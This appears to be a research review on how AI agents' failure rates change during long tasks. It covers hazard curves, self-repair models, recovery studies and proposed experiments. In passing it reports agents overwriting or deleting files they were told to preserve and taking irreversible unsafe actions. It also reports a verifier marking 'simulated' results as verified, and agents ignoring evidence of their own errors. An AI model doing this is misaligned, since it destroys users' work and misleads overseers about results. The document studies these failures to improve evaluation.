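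A constant error rate fitted badly on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length, between 7 and 344 symbols depending on the combination, and then collapsed. A Weibull curve, also called a stretched exponential, fitted best on 14 of the 19. These curves have a shape parameter above 1, which means the error rate rises with length, whereas Hamilton's fits to METR's data have one below 1. Mixing easy and hard problems makes the drop in accuracy more gradual, so differences between problems can't explain a shape parameter above 1.

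Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate at later ones. Earlier mistakes in the output can't cause this effect, because an output with any mistake has already failed. Either the first-error hazard rises along the output, or longer problems are harder from the first symbol. Their formula fits the second explanation just as well, since it makes the error rate at every step depend on the total length. Zhao lists this study, along with Sinha and colleagues' and one by Serval (2026), among experiments that directly address the hazard within a task, but accuracy on whole outputs has the same ambiguity as METR's data.

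Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism. Small inaccuracies in attention, the process by which a model picks out relevant earlier text, add up over the length of the input, and the model gives a wrong answer once their total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise rate and the number of directions in which an error can push the answer. With two directions, it simplifies to

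accuracy = 1 − 2^(−(H/c)²)

where c is the length of the problem and H is the length at which accuracy is 50%. Accuracy is 94% at half that length and 16% at twice it, compared with 71% and 25% under a constant hazard. The implied pooled hazard rises until accuracy has dropped to about 58%, then falls. At eight times H, accuracy is 1.1%, above the 0.4% that a constant hazard would give.

The later fall can happen without the model becoming more reliable. In this theory, the size of the accumulated error depends on the input. If each input keeps its relative error size as it gets longer, the model always solves it up to some length and never beyond. The pooled hazard then falls only because the inputs that the model can still solve have unusually small errors.

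Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of them well, but the results deviated from it systematically in some cases, and it failed completely in one. Since they also scored whole outputs, the good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism behind it.

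*Beyond pass@1* used realistic tasks, such as repairing code and merging files. For some models, success fell faster as tasks got longer than a constant hazard predicts. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in their errors, but for a given number of errors, persistence should make success fall more slowly, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. If 1% of steps are wrong and errors are independent, 37% of 100-step runs have no errors, compared with about 90% if the same number of errors comes in bursts of ten.

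Another explanation is that longer tasks may have been harder from the beginning. In the paper's data, the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. But each task has only three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a long task usually involves more work, and a constant hazard would also produce more failures there.

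### Where agents first go wrong in real tasks

In records of realistic work, the first mistake often comes early. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The median starting point of the fault that led to the failure was 18% of the way through the run. This suggests a falling hazard but isn't enough to establish one.

First, the sample contains no successful runs, so we don't know how many runs passed each point without an error. With a constant hazard and runs of equal length, the median first error falls near the middle of the run if errors are rare, and earlier as they become more common. A median 18% of the way through would require about 98% of all runs to contain an error. If fewer did, the hazard must have been higher at the start, or the sample must have included some very hard tasks on which agents failed almost at once.

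Second, an error can lengthen the run that contains it. Wang et al. describe an agent that sent a question to the wrong colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The longer the agent waits, the earlier its mistake appears as a fraction of the run.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces a more suitable dataset, Traverse. It covers runs of 20 to 200 steps in several fields and includes each run's outcome and the position of the first mistake, as located by people. The first-error hazard at each step would be the number of runs with their first mistake there, divided by the number that reached that step without a mistake. This estimate would still need correcting for differences between tasks, ideally using repeated runs of each task.

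*ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found that most of them eventually dealt with errors that produced an explicit warning. In long runs, however, they overlooked details they had read early on and skipped final steps when they had no reminder. The risk of omissions could therefore rise towards the end of a task even while the risk of faulty commands fell.

### How far the type of task explains the disagreements

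The clearest disagreement is between *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which found geometric declines, and Hou and colleagues, who found abrupt collapses in every model. The type of task explains only part of the difference, because both studies used simple, repetitive work. A model's strength relative to the task may matter more. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also found abrupt collapses where strong models began with near-perfect accuracy, and Hou and colleagues tested only models that were among the strongest of 2025.

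The studies also disagree about whether shortening the context helps. Sinha and colleagues improved a Gemma3 model's accuracy by showing it only the most recent turns. Their task was to keep a running total, which needs only the previous answer, so deleting old turns removed nothing useful. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a shortened history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. That study also carried the current state forward, but it suggests that its models did worse because they lost their own earlier reasoning.

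These repetitive tasks differ from METR's in ways that probably favor a rising hazard. The model has to keep track of more text at every step, the work never gets easier, and the model learns nothing that would help it later. In a software project, an agent may face its hardest decisions at the start and then have working tests to guide it, so the first-error hazard could fall even for a model whose hazard rises on long sums.

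The age and size of the models limit the comparison further. The rising first-error hazards in Sinha and colleagues' and Zhao's experiments come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and three much larger models showed little or no rise on the running-total task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* used systems such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were old when it appeared in August 2026. The controlled studies tested their strongest model, GPT-5, only on complete answers and without tools. The rising hazards on artificial tasks are therefore weak evidence about how the leading agents of late 2026 behave during hours of software work.

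## Do agents notice and repair their own mistakes, and would that make the hazard fall?

Hamilton and Ord both linked a falling hazard to self-correction. But "self-correction" can refer to three processes, and they affect the hazard differently.

*Repair* means the agent makes a mistake and then undoes it. It might break a configuration file, see that the program no longer starts, and restore the file. *Learning* means the agent makes fewer new mistakes because it knows the task better. After an hour in an unfamiliar code base, it may know which functions are fragile. *Depletion* means fewer things are left that can go wrong. Choosing a database layout is risky, but once the agent has chosen well, the rest of the work may be routine.

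Learning and depletion lower the hazard as a task goes on. Depletion would do so even if the agent never learned or repaired anything, because the work itself becomes safer. Repair lowers the hazard at every stage, but it makes the hazard fall over time only if the agent gets better at repairing. Similarly, in Hamilton's whale example, suppressing errors well would keep a whale's risk of cancer low for its size, but this doesn't imply that the risk falls as the whale ages.

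### A model with repair

Suppose a run is always in one of three states: on track, off track (the agent has made a mistake that it could still repair) or failed (nothing the agent does can save the task). While on track, the agent makes errors at a rate of 0.5 per hour. While off track, it repairs its mistake at a rate of 2 per hour and fails, for example by overwriting the only copy of some data, at a rate of 0.5 per hour. These rates stay constant throughout the task.

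Only off-track runs can fail, so the hazard is 0.5 × b, where b is the share of surviving runs that are off track. That share changes at the rate

b′ = 0.5(1 − b) − 2b − 0.5b(1 − b)

The three terms represent new errors, repairs, and failures that remove off-track runs from the survivors. Every run starts on track, so b and the hazard both start at zero. They rise until the terms balance at b = 3 − √8 ≈ 0.17, which gives a hazard of about 0.09 per hour. Without repair, b approaches 1 and the hazard approaches 0.5 per hour.

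| Time into the task | Hazard without repair | Hazard with repair | Hazard implied by pass rates, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 15 minutes | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 1 hour | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 4 hours | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 8 hours | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Repair at a constant rate therefore keeps the hazard low but doesn't make it decline. The hazard declines only if one of the rates changes. For example, if the agent learned enough to cut its error rate from 0.5 to 0.1 per hour, the hazard would drop from 0.09 to 0.02.

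The last column differs because METR scores a run when it ends. A run that is off track at that moment counts as a failure, even if the agent could have repaired the mistake with more time. The pass rate on tasks of t hours is then the share of runs that are on track at time t:

0.854 e^(−0.086t) + 0.146 e^(−2.91t)

If we read these pass rates as a survival curve, the hazard starts at 0.5, because an agent has no time to repair errors on a very short task. It then falls for about two hours and levels off. The 50% horizon is 6.2 hours and the 80% horizon is 55 minutes. A Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of 0.59, about the value Ord gives for agents. Without repair, the pass rate would fall exactly exponentially with task length. Ord therefore had some reason to link a flatter curve to better error correction.

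But the same formula also describes an agent that never repairs its mistakes, if its hazard is constant at 0.086 per hour on 85% of its tasks and at 2.91 per hour on the other 15%. The two agents would have identical success curves, so a falling overall hazard doesn't show that an agent repairs its mistakes.

Repeated runs would barely distinguish these two agents. At the 50% horizon, the repairing agent would succeed on both of two runs of the same task 25% of the time, and the other agent would do so 29% of the time. Zhao's method for estimating the within-task shape would give the repairing agent a k of about 0.66, whereas his estimates for leading agents in METR's data are all above 1. Therefore, the kind of repair in the model can't be the main reason METR's curves are flat, unless long tasks are harder from the start.

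### Estimating the rates from records of runs

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose a more general model of this kind, called an absorbing Markov chain. Their software groups an agent's steps into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. It then counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success, or to final failure. If the matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between the intermediate states and the vector R holds the probability of succeeding directly from each one, the chance of success within d steps is the entry for the starting state in

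(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) R

Tran-Truong and Le call this quantity the "reliability decay curve", as the benchmark literature does, although it can only rise with d. It describes how soon agents succeed, not their hazard of failing. One could calculate that hazard from the same chain, since it includes the probability of failing from each state.

The method assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout a run, which rules out learning. Tran-Truong and Le therefore add two checks. The first tests whether an agent's last two states predict its next state better than its last state alone, and the second compares predicted and actual times to success. In 15 simulated datasets where the last two states mattered, the first check detected the problem every time and the second never did.

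However, a failed check would not show that agents learn. If the data mix easy and hard tasks, an agent that has just retried twice is more likely to be on a hard task, so its earlier states will help predict its next one even if its probabilities never change during a task. We also don't yet have estimates of repair rates for real agents from this method, because Tran-Truong and Le validated it only on synthetic runs. Public records of runs lacked the step-by-step details it needs.

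### How often agents recover

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* gives the broadest count of recoveries. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, most of them on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path to a solution.

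Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing visibly broke, they caught it on their own in only about one run in seven. The figures on noticing are less certain than those on solving, because language models judged from the agent's written reasoning whether it had noticed. The recovery rate also doesn't cover the roughly 43% of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no single decisive mistake.

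In the three-state model, the agent repairs 80% of its errors before they become fatal. If it repaired only 30.5%, with the other two rates unchanged, its hazard would climb to 0.26 per hour instead of 0.09.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, measured how recovery depends on the time since the mistake. They ran six models on 184 long computer tasks, many involving several applications, and collected 619 failed runs. In each failed run, they identified the earliest decisive mistake that the agent did not undo. They then restored the computer to its state immediately after the mistake, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue.

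Without a hint, the models flagged that something was wrong in only 19.8% to 37.7% of these attempts. When a model continued from immediately after the mistake and noticed it, it took an average of 9.3 to 42.1 steps to do so, depending on the model. Agents were less likely to recover when more steps had passed since the error. The table combines results from the three strongest models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3.

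| Steps since the mistake | Recoveries | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 of 137 | 23% |
| 5 | 17 of 86 | 20% |
| 10 | 11 of 66 | 17% |
| 15 | 6 of 45 | 13% |
| 20 or 25 | 3 of 49 | 6% |

No model recovered at 25 steps. Hu and colleagues link this to memory, because each agent could see only its 20 most recent screenshots, which by then no longer included the one showing the mistake. The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are small. Across all six models, recoveries fell from five in 247 attempts at 20 steps to none in 180 at 25. Claude Opus 4.8 had only seven attempts at 25 steps, and even if it kept its 18% success rate from 20 steps, it would fail all seven about a quarter of the time.

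These rates understate how often agents repair their mistakes in general, because the experiment measures second attempts from states in which the same model had already failed once. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started them afresh, and any mistakes it repaired in those runs are missing from the data. The decline in repair with distance is the more useful finding. If old errors are harder to repair than new ones, off-track runs that the agent is unlikely to save will accumulate, and the hazard will climb higher than it would at a constant repair rate.

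### Announced and silent errors

Agents are much better at recovering from a mistake when it produces an immediate signal, such as an error message, a failed test or an obviously wrong screen. Some mistakes produce no such signal, as when an agent misreads a figure and copies it into a report.

In Hu and colleagues' data, slips in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong button, usually show up on the next screen. When the models took over right after a mistake, they recovered from 33 of 118 such slips (28%) but from only 15 of the 501 other mistakes (3%). They never recovered from a planning error without a hint.

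The two hints helped with different kinds of silent error. Warning the model that something had gone wrong added 15 recoveries, 13 of them from misreadings. Telling it where the mistake was added another 23, 19 of them from planning errors. For the three strongest models at all distances, the warning raised the recovery rate from 18% to 24%, and giving the location raised it to 37%.

Finding the mistake was often not enough, however. When an error had spread across applications, telling the agent where it began raised the share of runs that returned to the right application from 33% to 93%. But only about one in ten of the runs that returned there succeeded, with or without that hint.

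*ASIWorld* tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in a seven-hour survival game. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found something to eat, and every agent whose building site the game rejected eventually found a valid one, though one agent had 468 commands rejected first. High recovery rates can therefore reflect a forgiving environment as well as a capable agent. In the three-state model, the repair rate may be low, but the agent has plenty of time to recover because almost nothing in the game is fatal.

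The same agents did worse when the game gave no signal of a mistake. Five of them built all 37 pieces of a shelter, but two of the five, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then moved on without fitting a lock. The lock needed only two pieces of wood and one of stone, and its instructions were on the same page of the guide as the shelter's.

Tests seem to compensate for an agent's failure to notice mistakes. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents on SWE-bench overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents on Terminal-Bench usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. The paper attributes the difference to richer feedback on SWE-bench. That is probably part of the reason, but Terminal-Bench agents also get error messages from the command line,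 and the two sets of runs used different tasks and models. In 84.1% of the failed runs on these two benchmarks, the final step gave no sign that anything was wrong.

### The case for a hazard that really falls

An agent's hazard could fall during a task if a growing share of its errors were announced rather than silent. At the start of a software project, the agent may have no tests, so many of its errors are silent. Once it has written good tests, later errors are announced and it can repair more of them. If it made errors at the same rate but the share it repaired rose from 30.5% to 72%, fewer errors would become fatal, and the hazard in the three-state model would fall from 0.26 to 0.12 per hour.

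*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repair can achieve when a program checks an agent's work. Each of its 82 engineering tasks has several requirements. After every submission, the program describes the first problem it finds, and the agent can keep working until it has failed at the same requirement five times in a row. Seven models solved between 28% and 73% of the tasks this way.

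Zhuang and colleagues then gave agents a tool that restores their files and working record to an earlier point while keeping a note of what they had learned. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a separate test, they continued each of 50 stuck runs both with and without the tool. Agents recovered in 15 runs with it and 4 without it. The tool needs an outside checker to signal to the agent that it is stuck, and it can't undo effects outside the agent's own files, such as a message already sent.

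Rewinding helped only slightly on tasks where ordinary runs were short, but much more where they were long. Repair also helps more on longer tasks in the three-state model, where it raises the pass rate from 61% to 79% on one-hour tasks and from 14% to 61% on four-hour tasks. The rewinding result is good evidence that repair can make success decline more slowly as tasks get longer. It isn't direct evidence about METR's curve, because Zhuang and colleagues measured task length by the length of the agents' runs, which tend to be longer on harder tasks.

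The same experiments contain some evidence that what an agent learns from a failure can help it avoid failing again in the same task. When it could rewind, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time if it kept a note of the failed attempt and 51.2% if it didn't.

*ASIWorld* reports something similar over a longer period. The stronger agents spent the early part of the game reading guides and debugging scripts, then progressed rapidly once a script worked. We would expect this pattern if an agent were learning, although faster progress isn't the same as fewer errors per hour, and each agent played only once.

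In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the share of mistakes that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of runs to 39% in the last. That share would fall even if agents kept making new mistakes at the same rate, because the consequences of old ones accumulate, so the drop isn't evidence of learning.

Depletion has less support. A half-finished project may have fewer decisions left than a new one, but it also contains more work that an agent can destroy. Zhuang and colleagues designed their tasks so that later actions can undo requirements the agent has already met. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini repaired a software library correctly, then ran a script with the wrong setting and overwrote six files it had been told to preserve. The runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* included 65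 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when agents deleted files to free up space.

### Training agents to recover

Agents may be able to recover more often than they do. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, put computer-use agents into faulty states and checked whether they returned to an earlier, intact one. Agents that carried on with the task rarely did so. When the researchers asked agents to go back and described the state to return to, success rose more than tenfold. Part of that increase comes from the description, since an agent working alone has to work out which state to return to. An agent that doesn't go back may still recover, because it can repair a mistake without restoring an earlier state.

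In most training, models learn to complete tasks from a clean start. Xie, Feng and colleagues (*ReTerm*, 2026) instead trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on situations that failed runs left behind. The model first learned from a stronger model's repairs, then practiced continuing from its own failures. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

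The trained model recovered more often from every type of error the researchers examined. It still recovered at most 32% of the time from each type except tool-use errors, which commonly produce a message. Its score on a mathematics competition, which involves no interaction with an environment, also rose from 73.3% to 93.3%. The training therefore seems to have improved its general problem-solving too, so we can't attribute the whole gain on Terminal-Bench to better recovery.

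Hu and colleagues separated the two effects better by training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B either on successful runs from a clean start or on a similar amount of text showing recoveries from mistakes. Training on the clean runs raised its success rate on fresh tasks from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate unchanged at 0.35%. Training on recoveries instead raised the success rate to 24.5% and the recovery rate to 10.3%, but that model still never recovered from a mistake made 20 or more steps earlier.

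Training also seems to help models notice mistakes. When six leading models were asked to find the first mistake in completed runs, each found it in fewer than a third of cases. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes Scout, a much smaller model trained for this purpose, which did better than any of them. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. An agent could in principle use such a checker during a run to catch some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

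Better recovery would make agents more reliable on long tasks, whether or not it made the hazard fall during a task. In the three-state model, doubling the repair rate from 2 to 4 per hour lowers the eventual hazard from 0.09 to 0.05 per hour, but the hazard still rises to that level and stays there. To make the hazard fall during a task, training would have to teach agents habits that help more later in the run, such as writing tests early or keeping a record of what has already failed.

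## Which experiments would separate self-correction from the survival of easy tasks?

Agents that correct themselves and a suite that mixes easy and hard tasks can produce the same success curve. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to set how far into a task the agent is, instead of observing only the runs that get that far. Labor economists have done something similar to find out whether long unemployment itself makes it harder to get a job.

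### How economists separated the two for unemployment

For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to about 3,000 job postings in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned each applicant either a current job or a spell of unemployment lasting one to 36 months. Applicants with long spells were therefore no worse on average than the others, but the callback rate still fell from about 7% at one month of unemployment to 4% at eight months, then leveled off.

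Selection can't explain that decline. But a callback isn't a job offer, and fictitious applicants can't get discouraged or search harder. A similar experiment with AI agents would assign the history by giving all of them the same half-finished project, but only some of them the record of the work so far.

Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2023), in *Decomposing Duration Dependence in a Stopping Time Model*, used Austrian records of more than a million workers who had each been out of work at least twice. The pooled hazard of finding a job peaked at around ten weeks. With the effect of selection removed, the hazard rose until about 20 weeks and then fell much less than the pooled hazard did. Selection lowered the pooled hazard by about 65% over the first half-year and by more than 90% over two years.

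For agents, the counterpart is repeated runs of a task with the time of the first error recorded, which METR's data lack. Such records would also allow a test of Zhao's frailty model, in which a single number multiplies each task's hazard. If the model is right, tasks on which the first run went wrong later should have a lower hazard in the second run. The same assumption about workers implies that those with longer first spells should have a lower hazard throughout their second spell, which the Austrian data contradict.

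Bhagia (2023), in *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*, compared US workers who had more than two months' notice of a layoff with similar workers who had one to two months. In the first 12 weeks, the exit rate from unemployment was seven percentage points higher for the long-notice group, mainly because more of them moved straight to a new job. After that, the long-notice group's exit rate was lower. Bhagia infers that the most employable people in that group had already found jobs.

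By this method, changes in who was still unemployed explain only a quarter of the 43.6% fall in the exit rate over the first five months, but most of the fall over 48 weeks. The method assumes that notice is unrelated to unobserved employability once the groups are matched on observed characteristics, and that notice has no direct effect after the first 12 weeks.

An experimenter could copy this with a temporary handicap, such as taking away an agent's search tool for the first hour of half its runs. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 0.2 per hour and half have 2 per hour, as in the earlier example, and the handicap doubles both. When it ends, the surviving handicapped runs would fail at 0.25 per hour and the other surviving runs at 0.46, because the handicap would have eliminated more of the runs on hard tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, the two rates would be the same. The handicap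 must not do lasting damage, because poor early work would raise the later hazard and hide the difference.

The unemployment studies disagree on how an individual's chances of finding work change over time. Alvarez and colleagues found a rise followed by a modest fall, while Bhagia found a fall followed by a rise until benefits ran out. They studied different countries and groups of workers, so both could be right. An agent's hazard could also change direction during a task, and a single within-task shape k would hide that.

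### Repeated runs with fixed checkpoints

In this design, an evaluator chooses tasks of one length that have natural stages, and decides before any run how a program will test the work at the end of each stage. In a data project, one test might check whether the cleaned table contains the right rows. The evaluator runs each task several times, saves a copy of the agent's files after each stage, and tests the copies later so that the agent gets no extra feedback.

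For each task, the analysis compares the share of runs without an error at the end with the square of the share without an error halfway, as Zhao did for the two halves of his chains. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time. With a constant hazard, 71% of its runs would be without an error halfway, and the square of 71% is 50%. If k were 0.6, the steepest fall that Hamilton's and Ord's fits suggest, 63% would be without an error halfway, and the square would be 40%. If k were 1.9, the figures would be 83% and 69%.

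An agent that repairs its mistakes can be wrong at one checkpoint and right at the next. The evaluator should therefore record whether the work is correct at each checkpoint, as well as whether it has been correct at every checkpoint so far, which is the measure Zhao's comparison uses. The results at each checkpoint show how often agents return to a correct state between checkpoints, and whether they do so more often late in a task.

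### The same task at two lengths

To test whether long tasks are harder from the start, an evaluator can give an agent a long task and, separately, just the opening part of that task, with the same content and scoring. The agent attempts each version several times, in shuffled order, and the evaluator compares how often it gets the shared part right in each.

Zhao's exact test randomly flips the signs of the gaps between the two versions thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average gap is as large as the observed one. An effect that helps on some tasks and hurts on others can cancel out in the average, so Zhao also derives an estimate of the average squared gap, which is zero only if length makes no difference to any task.

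Evaluators who can't run every task at both lengths can run half the tasks at each length. Zhao tried this by splitting the 100 chains from two of his experiments in 200 random ways. The test still detected the effect in every split for one experiment and in 76% of splits for the other. The effect in these data was already known to be large, so the results don't show how often the test would work on new tasks.

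### A surviving agent against a fresh one

The restart design is the closest to the résumé experiment:

1. Run the agent to a checkpoint and keep the runs whose work passes the test.
2. Save the files and the agent's full history from each of these runs.
3. Let the original agent continue from each saved point several times.
4. Give the same files and the same remaining work to fresh agents that have no history.
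5. Compare how often each group finishes correctly.

The original and fresh agents start from the same state of the same task, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can't create a difference between them. If the original agent does better, it has learned something useful that isn't in the files, whereas a better result from the fresh agent means that the history hurts performance.

The remaining work may also be less likely to cause failure than the earlier work, which would help both groups equally. To detect this, the evaluator can start fresh agents at several points in the same task and compare their failure rates over equal amounts of work. The starting points should come from a reference solution if possible. Otherwise, late starting points exist only for tasks on which some run got that far, and those tasks tend to be easier.

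The nearest existing result comes from Zhao's chains. When Qwen3-8B restarted at step 25 from the correct value, it regained the accuracy it had lost late in the long chain. But as Zhao notes, the experiment can't separate the effect of the shorter lists from the effect of removing the model's earlier reasoning.

Two more versions of the experiment would show whether the long lists or the model's earlier reasoning caused the errors. The first would give the fresh model the correct value and the full-length lists. The second would keep the model's earlier reasoning but cut the lists down to the entries it still needed. If the long lists were the cause, only the second version would restore the accuracy, and if the earlier reasoning was the cause, only the first would.

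Several agent benchmarks contain parts of the restart design. *ContinuityBench* interrupts agents at controlled points, resumes the partly completed task from the live environment, and varies how much the resuming agent learns about the earlier work. It would become the full restart design if it also checked that the work was correct at the interruption.

*No Reset* (2026) runs the same tasks either separately or one after another in a single session of up to 40 tasks, with histories of up to 900,000 tokens. It can measure how a long history affects performance when the difficulty of the tasks stays the same. But because the history comes from other tasks, it may contain more clutter and less useful information than the history of a single long project.

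*Recovery-Bench* starts agents with the environments and action histories of failed runs. Their results differed markedly from those in fresh contexts. GPT-5, for example, was relatively weak on fresh command-line tasks but did much better in these recoveries. Because the environment and the history both come from the failed run, the benchmark can't separate their effects.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) resets the code environment once during a long data analysis and compares the agent's later answers with those from a run without a reset. Resetting helped on tasks where the agent scored low without a reset and hurt on tasks where it scored high. Part of this pattern would appear even if resetting had no effect, because tasks that score unusually low in one run tend to score higher in another. A second run without a reset would show how much of the gain comes from resetting.

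### Errors planted at different depths

If agents get better at repairing mistakes as they work, they should recover more often from an error late in a task than from the same error early on. Agents' own mistakes are a poor test of this because late mistakes may differ from early ones and may come from harder tasks. An evaluator can avoid this problem by planting the same error at both points.

The evaluator starts runs from verified states at several depths in the task and introduces the same type of error at each, such as a wrong unit in a configuration file. Only half of the runs give the agent a way to check its work, such as a working test suite. Every run gets the same number of steps after the error, because an agent near its step limit would otherwise have less time to repair it. Some runs should have no planted error, to measure how often the agent fails without one.

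*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) shows how to plant such an error. Its software intercepts an agent's first tool call before it runs and changes one value to something wrong but valid, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off. The agent can detect the error only from the result of the altered call. Because the error always comes in the first call, the experiment doesn't show whether recovery differs for errors later in a task.

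An experiment that plants errors needs to control whether and when the agent can discover them. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal a planted error before it does harm, only afterward, or never. Two failed runs can therefore look identical even though only one of the agents had a chance to notice the error. If errors planted late in a task were easier to notice than early ones, agents would appear to get better at repair as the task went on.

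Agents may also ignore the evidence they have. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 68 contained evidence against the error before its effects showed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out cases in which evidence led to a successful repair. The figures still show why an evaluator should record whether the agent saw the evidence as well as whether it was available. For example, a test suite might make no difference because the agents never ran it.

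### What each design should find

The table gives the result to expect if only one explanation were true. "Mixing only" means that each task has a constant hazard that doesn't depend on its length. In the last column, the hazard is constant during a run but higher for longer tasks.

| Comparison | Mixing only | Hazard falls within tasks | Hazard rises within tasks | Difficulty grows with length |
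|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free at the end, against the halfway rate squared | Equal | Higher | Lower | Equal |
| Shared part of a short and a long task | Same accuracy | Same accuracy | Same accuracy | Lower accuracy in the long task |
| Continuing agent against a fresh one | No difference | Continuing agent better if it has learned; no difference if the work gets safer | Fresh agent better if its history is a burden; no difference if the work gets riskier | Fresh agent better if it sees only the remaining work |
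| Planted errors, late against early | Same recovery | More recovery late if repair improves | Less recovery late if repair gets harder | Same recovery |

None of the four comparisons separates all the explanations. Checkpoints show whether the hazard rises or falls but not why, and comparing two lengths shows only whether length matters from the start. The planted errors test one reason for a falling hazard, that the agent gets better at repairing its mistakes. If repair improves because checking improves, late errors should no longer be repaired more often than early ones when the agent has no means of checking.

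More than one explanation can be true at once. On Zhao's chains, the shared steps were harder in the longer task and the risk also rose during the run, while differences between chains may have been lowering the pooled hazard.

### Whether to split long work among fresh agents

Some people have concluded from the falling hazard that splitting a month's work among several agents is a mistake, because each fresh agent goes back to the high risk at the start of a task. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its success curve is a Weibull with κ = 0.7. It completes 69.4% of 16-hour tasks and 16% of 160-hour tasks. By their argument, if ten fresh agents each do 16 hours of a 160-hour plan, all ten succeed only 0.694^10, or about 2.6%, of the time, so a single agent would be about six times as likely to finish.

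This calculation is correct if the hazard falls within tasks and all plans of the same length are equally hard. It is wrong if plans differ in difficulty and each has a constant hazard, because all ten parts of a plan then share its difficulty. Multiplying the average success rate by itself treats the parts as if they came from ten unrelated plans. The ten agents would actually finish 16% of plans, the same share as one agent.

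If the hazard instead rose in proportion to elapsed time, splitting each plan into ten parts would cut its total risk to a tenth. In Zhao's frailty model, with the same success curve, the ten agents would finish 44% of plans. They would also finish 44% if the hazard were constant during a run but proportional to the task's length, provided each agent saw only its own part.

So a single success curve can't show whether splitting a task would be disastrous, harmless or very helpful. The restart design would show which is true for a given agent and kind of work.

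These figures assume that handing over has no drawbacks and that nobody checks the parts. If each part were reliably checked and retried whenever it failed, splitting would be better even if the hazard fell within tasks. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the ten parts would take about 230 hours of work on average, while repeating the whole plan until it succeeded would take about 1,000. Without a check, a fresh agent may inherit a mistake along with the files. Zhao's fresh start used a value known to be correct, and he notes that in practice this value would need to be verified.

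### How many tasks and runs a test needs

Zhao's experiments give a rough guide to how large a useful test should be. He ran 100 chains eight times at each length, and his estimate of the average loss of accuracy on the shared steps had a margin of error of about five percentage points. This implies that the loss on individual chains had a standard deviation of about 24 points. The table shows how many tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of a given size at the 5% significance level, assuming agent tasks vary as much as his chains did.

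| Average loss on informative tasks | Tasks, if all are informative | Tasks, if one in three is | Runs per agent in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 20 | 60 | 960 |
| 10 points | 45 | 135 | 2,160 |
| 5 points | 180 | 540 | 8,640 |

The third column is probably more realistic. Tasks where an agent always or never gets the shared part right provide almost no information about the effect of length, and GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon.

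METR's standard procedure involves about 1,400 runs per agent, so 2,160 is feasible. Finding enough tasks is harder. METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, and related tasks provide less information than unrelated ones. Few of the 228 tasks are likely to have an opening part that could stand as its own task. For a fixed number of runs, an evaluator would learn more about the average effect by adding tasks than by repeating the same ones.

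The checkpoint design needs similar sample sizes. Judging by the uncertainty in Zhao's results, detecting a hazard that falls as steeply as k = 0.6 would take about 70 informative tasks with eight runs each. Detecting a rise as steep as k = 1.9 would take about 20 tasks, because the gap between the two rates is nearly twice as large. Detecting a slight fall, with k = 0.9, would take well over a thousand. A small study could therefore rule out a steep fall but not a slight one.

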